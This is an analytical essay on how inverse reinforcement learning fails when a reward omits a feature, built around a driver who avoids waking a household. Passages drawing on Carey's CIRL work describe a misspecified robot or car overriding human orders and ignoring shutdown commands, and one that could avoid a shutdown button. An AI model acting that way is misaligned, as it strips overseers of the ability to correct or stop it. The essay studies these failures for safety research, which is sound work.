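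The algorithm first fits the shared reward with every zₙ set to 0, then freezes that reward. It then fits the adjustments, with a penalty on their size, so they account only for what the shared reward couldn't explain. The penalty counts each adjustment once per record, however many decisions it affects.

In simulated navigation tasks, the learner saw an agent's position but not which way it was meant to turn. The average size of z was 1.2 when one left-or-right choice was hidden, 1.1 when one hidden fact determined two turns, and 2.7 when two independent hidden facts did. In a simulator of cancer treatment, it rose from 0.54 to 1.65 as the researchers hid more of the patient's state.

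The real data came from 1,684 intensive care admissions in Boston, in which doctors treated low blood pressure with fluids, drugs that raise it, both, or neither.

| What the learner sees | Actions matched by ordinary IRL | Actions matched with adjustments | Average size of z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time only | 55% | 90% | 13.66 |
| Time and variables that predict treatment poorly | 55% | 91% | 13.56 |
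| All recorded variables | 63% | 89% | 5.63 |

The last column is the most informative, because adding variables that predict little leaves z almost unchanged, while adding useful ones more than halves it. The match of about 90% is weaker evidence, because the method could memorise what the doctors did. With 30 points and four possible treatments, each stay gets 120 adjustable numbers, but the average stay contains about 60 recorded steps, so only the penalty prevents memorisation. Benac and colleagues say that even the full records may lack things doctors knew, such as what they observed at the bedside. That could explain the remaining 5.63, but so could disagreements or mistakes among the doctors, which the method assumes are mostly absent.

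### Noise can look like omission

In the log that records only "10 minutes or 8 minutes", a night driver whose household is at home on a random half of nights looks exactly like a driver who flips a coin. No method could distinguish the two drivers using only these logs, so Benac and colleagues' method would add the same adjustments for both.

More detailed records would help distinguish the driver from a coin flipper. If the driver passes the junction twice in one night, and the household is either in or out all night, the driver's two choices will match 79% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flipper.

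A misfit in the records could come from a wrong behaviour model rather than a missing feature. Bobu and colleagues say their method can't distinguish a reward class that is too small from a Boltzmann model that is wrong. Freedman and colleagues give an example in which the reward class contains the true reward. In one of their grids, the best path avoids the lava and never reaches the square marked "goal". A simulated person assumes that every path has to end at the goal, so they demonstrate a long path through lava. The robot infers that the person considered and rejected the better path. Its resulting belief is badly wrong and less certain than it should be, and a designer could easily mistake the low certainty for a sign of a missing feature.

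Freedman and colleagues describe an easily recognised case, in which a person does something the robot's model treats as impossible for them. The robot's assumptions must then be wrong, and it should switch to a safe default. The person's action still doesn't show which feature, if any, the robot lacks. If the cause is a known bias, a better model of people will remove the misfit, as in Hong, Bhatia and Dragan's tests. But a designer who models the night driver's detours as a bias also removes the misfit, which is the only evidence that the household matters.

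### When another feature can stand in

An omission may cause no misfit if the learner has a feature that is correlated with the missing one. Bobu and colleagues found this when they repeated the task of keeping the cup away from people's bodies from a different starting position. Some of the 12 demonstrations also kept the cup well away from the laptop, and from one of these the robot concluded, with a high β, that the person cared about the laptop. Other people took the shortest path that avoided their bodies, ignoring the laptop, and one of their demonstrations gave a low β for everything. When the robot combined all 12, it still favoured the laptop explanation, though with less confidence than when people really were avoiding the laptop.

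At the household junction, journey time is a proxy for quiet in the same way, and the test for pushes would not help there either. Steering the car onto the long route is the easiest way to add two minutes, so the correction looks efficient and the car would learn fully from it.

Varied data weaken the correlation by an amount that depends on the mix of trips. When only 5% of trips pass the household, the minutes-only learner estimates β at 0.84, compared with 1 for a driver who cares only about time, so the driver looks slightly careless. The evidence of an omission is strong, but it is all in that 5% of trips, and a single estimate of the driver's reliability hides it by averaging over every trip.

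Ngui and colleagues moved the laptop instead of the robot arm. This separates correlated features more directly, because the robot's motion stays the same, so it can't explain the difference. The quiet pair does this for the night driver by keeping the journey times the same and removing the household. But someone has to think of removing the household, and that person could simply add the missing feature instead.

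### Asking about features that demonstrations barely inform

Merker and colleagues look for a different warning sign. Their robot has a list of features and wants to know which ones the demonstrations failed to teach. They give each feature its own reliability βᵢ, so that the probability of a trajectory τ is

P(τ | θ, β) ∝ exp(Σᵢ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(τ)).

If the person paid no attention to feature i, then βᵢ is 0 and every value of the weight θᵢ fits the demonstrations equally well. The demonstrations look the same if the person attended to the feature but doesn't care about it (θᵢ = 0). The robot has to ask the person to tell these cases apart.

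The robot decides what to ask about by measuring how much each feature varies between demonstrations. People who try to keep a cup away from a laptop will hold it at a similar distance each time, while the distance will vary widely for people who aren't thinking about the laptop. The researchers simulate demonstrators who do and don't care about each feature to estimate how much variation to expect, and the robot picks the set of neglected features that best matches the demonstrations it sees. It names those features, requests new demonstrations and gives the named features more weight when it learns from the new demonstrations.

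In simulation, the robot started with 10 demonstrations that neglected one or two of four relevant features. It usually recovered the reward faster than robots that asked about random features. The table feature was an exception, because trajectories that did well on the other three features tended to keep the cup low anyway.

In the study with real people, all 12 participants heard beforehand what the robot was supposed to take into account, and the robot's explanation always named the right feature. The study therefore tested how people respond when the robot names the right feature, but not whether the robot would identify that feature itself. The small improvement also depended on the extra weight. Without it, the reward got worse by 0.017 even after an explanation. When every condition received the same weighting, the differences between them were no longer significant. Naming the feature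 seems to have helped largely because it gave the robot information about what the person was attending to.

A sequel, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), replaces the new demonstrations with an easier task in which the robot shows people two trajectories and asks which they prefer. The robot keeps what it learned about well-taught features, starts again with a flat prior on neglected ones and puts a prior near zero on those it considers irrelevant. In simulation, this beat the standard method by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions. When the robot explains what it is unsure about, it assumes that people answer by looking only at the features it named. If someone chooses a trajectory for another reason, the robot will attribute the choice to one of those features.

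Neither method lets the robot ask about a feature that isn't on its list, and filtering can shorten that list. In the earlier paper's simulations with distracting objects, a language model judged whether a typical person would consider each feature necessary for the task, and was prompted to answer "no" if this was unclear. This keeps the robot from asking about every fork and apple on the table, but it could also remove a relevant feature, such as a sleeping household when the task is driving home.

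Suppose the household stays on the list, but the driver doesn't care about it. At the household junction, this driver takes the short route 88% of the time, while the night driver takes it 12% of the time. The number of households woken per trip has a variance of 0.105 for both drivers, so the robot can't tell from the variance which driver it is watching. Merker and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats features as varying independently, although they are often correlated, as minutes and households are here.

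The minutes-only learner also fits this indifferent driver perfectly, so no test based on unexplained behaviour would detect the omission. Merker and colleagues suggest that a robot could first name the uncertain features and ask whether they matter. The driver would truthfully answer that waking people doesn't matter, and the robot would set the weight to 0. The language model's estimate of what a typical person would consider is the only input to these methods that doesn't come from the demonstrator. It could keep the household on the list of features when the driver would not, but the robot would still learn the weight from the driver.

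## Why results about one kind of error are read as covering another

The theorems showing that IRL tolerates some misspecification concern wrong behaviour models, whereas leaving out a feature misspecifies the reward class. Because both errors are called "misspecification", a reader may conclude that IRL also tolerates omitted features. That conclusion doesn't follow, but a designer who accepts it has little reason to test for a missing feature.

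Nobody appears to have made this argument in print, but several well-known texts do not rule it out. A few writers warned against something close to it in 2017 and 2018, before the main theorems about wrong behaviour models appeared.

### One word for several errors

In *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, Steinhardt gives the usual statistical definition, under which a model is misspecified if no setting of its parameters reproduces the true distribution of the data. An IRL model combines a reward class with a behaviour model, and only the combination is tested against the data, so a fault in either can make the whole model misspecified. Economists use the word just as broadly. *Which Misspecifications Persist* describes agents as misspecified when their prior beliefs rule out the process that generates their data, and lists overconfidence, omitted variables and a wrong functional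 form among the possible causes.

The definition is broad, but it can still miss an omitted feature entirely. At the household junction, a weight of +1 per minute reproduces the night driver's choices exactly, so the minutes-only learner counts as well specified there. It becomes misspecified only when the data also include the quiet pair.

Steinhardt's own example involves an omitted feature. A learner infers what drinks people like from what they buy, but its records don't include the temperature, and people want cold drinks on warm days. Steinhardt expects some mixture of three effects: the learner credits another variable that correlates with warm weather, becomes less certain about people's preferences, and moves the drinks' values closer together so that noise can explain the switching. The minutes-only learner shows the first effect when it is given only the household pair and credits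 the extra minutes. It shows the last when it is given both pairs and settles on a weight of 0.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, included Steinhardt's essay in a sequence on value learning for the AI Alignment Forum. In an introductory note, Shah asks whether one could hard-code a model of human biases, and he presents the essay as explaining why a "mis-specified human model" is worse than it seems. Readers therefore see an introduction about biases before an example about a missing variable.

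In the next essay of the sequence, Steinhardt and Evans again define misspecification broadly, as any case where the true model lies outside the family being considered. They then discuss three things a learner could get wrong about a person: which actions were possible, what the person knew, and what the person was planning in the long run. All three belong to the behaviour model. They add that there are probably other sources of error, but a reader who used their list as a checklist would not examine the features.

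In *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, a summary for a wider audience, Skalse and Abate (2023) use "misspecification" in a narrower sense, saying at the start that they mean misspecification of the behavioural model. They later report that the Boltzmann model is "robust to at least moderate misspecification", without repeating the qualifier. A reader who remembers only that sentence could easily apply it to a missing feature.

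In their 2024 sensitivity paper, Skalse and Abate contrast their work with earlier studies of wrong choice sets and wrong dynamics, and write that theirs covers "*all* forms of misspecification". In context, "all" means every way behaviour could depend on a reward already in the class. The framework can cover an omitted feature only if someone redescribes it as a quirk of behaviour. But in the closing discussion, they recommend training methods that allow for a misspecified reward function, so "misspecified" now describes the reward itself.

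Skalse's 2025 summary of their first paper has a similar ambiguity. Skalse writes that the main results make no assumptions about the true reward. That is correct for rewards that depend on a fixed set of states and actions, which the summary specifies near the beginning, but not for the reward of a driver who cares whether people are asleep when the states don't record it.

More precise labels for errors help only partly. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* separates behavioural misspecification, where the decision model is wrong, from statistical misspecification, where the learner's functions cannot represent the policy or its long-run values. A household missing from the log fits neither label well. It is closer to behavioural misspecification, but that label makes the omission look like something odd about the driver.

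### The assumption without a number

Hong and colleagues number two assumptions, that the data single out one reward and that the policies are strongly log-concave, and discuss both at length. They also assume that some setting of the parameters θ gives the true reward, which rules out omitted features. This assumption has no number and appears in one sentence of the set-up, next to the notation. Their limitations at the end of the paper cover log-concavity, identifiability and the choice of distance, but not this assumption. A reader who checked only the numbered assumptions would therefore miss it.

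The paper's framing makes this easier to miss. Hong and colleagues open by describing reward inference as central to aligning AI with what people "actually want", then write that, given the right guarantee, improving human models "will make AI agents more aligned with us". Their theorem bounds the error in θ, but a smaller error guarantees a better-aligned agent only if θ covers everything people care about. If θ covers only minutes, a car built from a perfect model of the night driver's habits still wakes the household. Hong and colleagues do discuss whose reward to learn and how to combine different people's values, but that is a separate moral question.

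Skalse and Abate are more explicit. They state in the section that defines robustness that the true reward lies in the chosen class, and they return to this in their discussion. But the abstract mentions only the behavioural model, and their summary for a wider audience proposes three extensions: distances between rewards, finite data, and more realistic models of behaviour. None of these concerns features or states, so a researcher who took up one of them would work on the first kind of error without addressing the third.

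Skalse and Abate's negative results carry over to the harder problem in which features may also be omitted, but positive results about β do not. They show that the standard models have no useful guarantee for a wrong discount rate when every reward is possible. Allowing for omitted features as well cannot restore one, because a guarantee that covered both errors together would also cover a wrong discount rate alone.

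### Uncertain about the weights, certain about the list

Stuart Russell's case for uncertain machines can also lead readers to confuse the two kinds of error. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he proposes that a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, and that it should start out uncertain about what they are and learn about them from human behaviour. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he calls this uncertainty crucial to building systems that are "provably beneficial", and wants machines that respond to human values "whatever they are". In an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, he expects such machines to be more robust, controllable and deferential. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That’s a Problem* (2020) gives a shorter version of his view, in which he expects AI systems to stay safe because they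 will be unsure what people want and will have to ask.

A working system has to represent uncertainty about preferences as a probability distribution over something specific, usually a set of parameters. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) describes agents with "uncertainty about what to value". CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is a formal game in which a person and a robot share the person's reward but only the person knows it. But in the formal model Carey starts from, the robot knows the whole reward formula except for a parameter θ.

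If θ is a list of weights, the robot is uncertain how much each listed feature matters but certain that no other feature matters. *Human Compatible* argues for uncertainty about human values in general, and a distribution over weights captures only part of that uncertainty. *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* gives a similar example from economics, in which an agent wrongly dismisses some macroeconomic indicators as irrelevant to returns and is unsure how well the others predict returns.

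More data can make the learner more confident in a wrong prediction. Suppose the minutes-only car learns from a driver who meets only the quiet pair. Its estimate of the weight on a minute, −1, is correct, and the standard deviation falls from about 0.15 after 100 trips to about 0.015 after 10,000. The car then reaches the household junction for the first time and computes that the short route is better by 2 points, with a standard deviation of 0.03. Under the driver's reward, the short route is worse by 2 points, so the car is wrong by 4 points, or about 130 of its standard deviations.

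Suppose the car had also kept a separate probability that waking people matters. None of the 10,000 trips would have changed it, because the driver makes the same choices on quiet roads whether or not waking people matters. The car's confidence about minutes is justified, but it would be a mistake to treat 0.03 as the uncertainty about what the driver wants.

Uncertainty doesn't guarantee that the robot will follow orders, either. In Carey's simplest game, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The person knows θ and tells the robot what to do. In one case in ten, a programming error has given the robot the formula 2 + 52θ for the risky action. The faulty robot is completely uncertain about θ, but it rates the risky action higher under both values, so it takes that action whatever the person orders. When θ is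 1, the person loses 50. On average, the game is worth at most −1.05 to the person. A shutdown button doesn't help, since the faulty robot has no incentive to obey that order either.

Carey's error is a wrong sign, but a missing feature can have the same effect. Suppose the minutes-only car believes that the passenger's weight on a minute is between −2 and −0.5. The passenger orders the long route to spare the household. Every weight in that range favours the short route, by between 1 and 4 points, so the car overrides the order however uncertain it is about which weight in the range is correct. If the passenger repeats the order every night, the car grows more confident that the weight is −0.5 and still takes the short route.

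Some researchers in this tradition have made the distinction themselves. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that being uncertain about the true reward is "only half the battle", because a robot also needs the right kind of uncertainty, which depends on what its designer's tests could have shown. Bobu and colleagues rely on the same distinction when they object to methods that only compare hypotheses with each other.

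### Would a broader prior be enough?

Russell was aware of the problem. Alex Turner, in *Thoughts on "Human-Compatible"*, reports that Russell advocates ensuring realizability and "(somehow)" allowing a machine to add previously unknown features as it goes. Shah writes in a newsletter about the book that Russell's answer is for a machine never to assign zero probability to any hypothesis. It could begin with a fairly simple set of hypotheses and expand the set when those hypotheses explain the data badly. In the limit, it would reach something like a universal prior, which gives some probability to every hypothesis that a computer program can express.

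This is the right kind of answer to an omitted feature, because it replaces a probability of zero with a small one that evidence can raise. With both pairs of routes in its data, the minutes-only learner would fit badly and expand its hypotheses, and it might then find the household if its observations showed where people were sleeping. But it would not expand them after seeing only the household pair, which +1 fits perfectly, or after seeing the 10,000 quiet trips. Including households in the prior from the start would work better than adding them only after a poor fit, since the learner would at least stay uncertain about them.

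Carey doubts that anyone could build such a prior. To be safe in this way, a system would have to be "uncertain about all things that could possibly matter", and Bayesian reasoning over all possible worlds and value functions is intractable. Real systems would rely on approximations, and designers would have to choose ones that still let the system learn the important parameters in every future situation where its values might diverge from ours. Shah thinks the expanding prior could work in principle, but notes that the computation may not be feasible and that it is unclear how the method would handle preferences that change over time.

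They also disagree about how worrying the critique is. Shah replies that it matters only if the machine's belief about the reward is wrong, since a machine with a correct belief would already know, for example, that people don't like being killed. In Shah's view, the critique is therefore worrying only if one can't even write down a reasonable prior, which is "quite a strong claim". But a reasonable prior must give some probability to features that its designers have not thought of. Designers can easily write down a sensible spread of weights for minutes and households, but it is much harder to do this for a consideration that nobody has yet mentioned, unless the prior is so general that the computational objection returns.

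A passage in the same newsletter may come closest to the mistaken inference. Russell's proposal requires a model of how preferences lead to behaviour, which Shah expects to be extremely hard to get completely right. Shah finds it plausible that people could correct mistakes in the model as they come up, because reward uncertainty makes the machine willing to accept shutdown. In Carey's game, that willingness disappears when the model is wrong in the relevant way. But Shah goes on to say that the protection isn't obviously sufficient, and accepts, when discussing Carey, that a machine with wrong beliefs about the reward would quite likely ignore shutdown commands.

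Carey also warns against assuming that protection from one error extends to another, writing that a system that addresses only some forms of misspecification will be "incorrigible with respect to the others". The example uses the trial period that Milli and colleagues proposed, in which a robot obeys at first and checks whether its model can account for the orders. Suppose the robot's model treats a better action and a worse one as the same action, and the robot always performs the worse one. Whichever action the person orders, the order matches the model's prediction, so the robot passes the test and keeps performing the worse action.

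For this reason Carey prefers a shutdown mechanism that depends on one small, verified module to one that depends on a correct prior. In the game, hard-coding the robot to obey shutdown orders raises the expected reward to 0.9. The gain disappears if the faulty robot can find a route that avoids the button.

### Moving the driver and mattering morally

Even a learner that could add features would need a way to choose them. The obvious criterion is how much each feature improves the prediction of behaviour, but this measures how much the feature influenced the demonstrator, which is different from its moral importance.

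Suppose the night driver cares a little about radio reception, valuing it at 1 point. On every trip through the quiet pair, one of the two routes has good reception, and each route has it equally often. Adding a radio feature to a learner whose only feature is minutes raises the average log-probability of the driver's choices by 0.050 per trip. Suppose instead that the driver doesn't care about the radio but passes the sleeping household on 1% of trips.

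| What the driver cares about besides minutes | How often it comes up | Gain in average log-probability from adding the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Radio reception, worth 1 point | Every trip | 0.050 |
| A woken household, worth 4 points | 1% of trips | 0.015 |
| A woken household, worth 400 points | 1% of trips | 0.021 |

If a designer could add only one more feature and chose it by predictive accuracy, they would choose the radio, even if the driver minded waking people 400 times as much as losing the signal. The statistics would be correct, because the radio affects far more choices.

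Steinhardt and Evans give an example in which predictive accuracy barely reflects the important part of a person's motivation. Someone spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve a goal on day 100. A learner that infers that the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. A learner that correctly infers the goal could reach 100%, but small mistakes about how the work leads to the goal could easily bring it below 99%, and then the worse account of the person's values would be the more accurate predictor.

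Steinhardt proposes requiring good predictions in many different situations, including ones that did not occur. The model would then have to be right about any part of a person's values that could have changed some action. This works for the night driver, since the quiet pair is such a situation. But the requirement still tests values by their influence on behaviour. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a long-term smoker who would go on smoking even if a universally effective treatment existed. The theory that Bob values smoking correctly predicts his actions in a wide range of imagined situations, but it may be false, because he may smoke only out of addiction. They call this a more profound kind of misspecification than the ones in Steinhardt's essay.

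The reverse case is a driver who never thinks about sleeping people. A learned reward that gives no weight to waking them describes this driver correctly. It becomes a moral error only when someone uses it to decide how a car should treat the people in the house.

### The authors do state their premises

The authors don't draw this conclusion, and it would be unfair to blame them for it. Skalse and Abate state where the true reward has to lie, and they recommend using IRL cautiously, examining the learned rewards and combining behaviour with other sources of data. Hong and colleagues state their parametrization in the set-up, as is usual in mathematics. Every theorem relies on simplifications, and there is good reason to hold the features fixed when studying the effects of varying human biases.

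This shows that the authors weren't careless, but it doesn't help a user decide whether the premise is true. An engineer can check some premises of a theorem by measurement, but not the premise that the reward class contains the true reward, because a reward can fit the data perfectly even when a feature is missing. Readers who know the results only from abstracts and summaries may not learn that there is a premise to check.

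### Larger classes and plain imitation

A stronger reply is that Skalse and Abate's main results are about the set of all reward functions on the given states and actions. That set leaves out far less than a short list of features does, so the learner can represent the driver's concern for the household wherever the states distinguish the relevant streets.

The drawback is that a good fit is no longer informative, because an unrestricted maximum entropy learner can explain any policy that gives every action some probability. This leaves no misfit to detect, so neither Russell's expanding prior nor any other test based on unexplained behaviour would ever be triggered.

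*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* shows that, as long as the dynamics and the discount rate stay fixed, every reward that explains the behaviour gives the same differences in value between policies, and copying the behaviour is enough to find one such reward. Which of these rewards is right matters only when something changes, such as the layout of the roads. The answer then depends on a normalization that the designer supplies, such as a rule that some default action always has a reward of 0. Until such a change, the large class of rewards gives the learner roughly what imitation would.

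The most practical reply is that a machine that copies people also protects the many things they respect but nobody lists. At the household junction, a car that matches the night driver's average journey time wakes people no more often than the driver does, even though it does not represent households. This protection works if the people are considerate and the circumstances stay the same, and it requires no theory of what they value.

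But people usually turn to IRL because the circumstances will change. Hong and colleagues infer a reward instead of cloning the human policy because one doesn't know in advance where the machine will have to act. Steinhardt and Evans add that humans and AI systems face different tasks and have different actions available. They write that a human policy is hard to transfer even when the task is nominally the same, and compare people driving in the 1930s with a self-driving car in 2016.

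A change of scale can be enough. The night driver takes the short route on 12% of nights, so if nobody else uses the street, the household wakes on 12% of nights. Suppose a company trains 50 cars to copy this driver, and every night each car passes the junction and chooses its route independently. Each car takes the short route as often as the driver does, but the household now wakes on 99.8% of nights. The driver might well have chosen differently knowing about 49 other cars, but the demonstrations contain no such situation.
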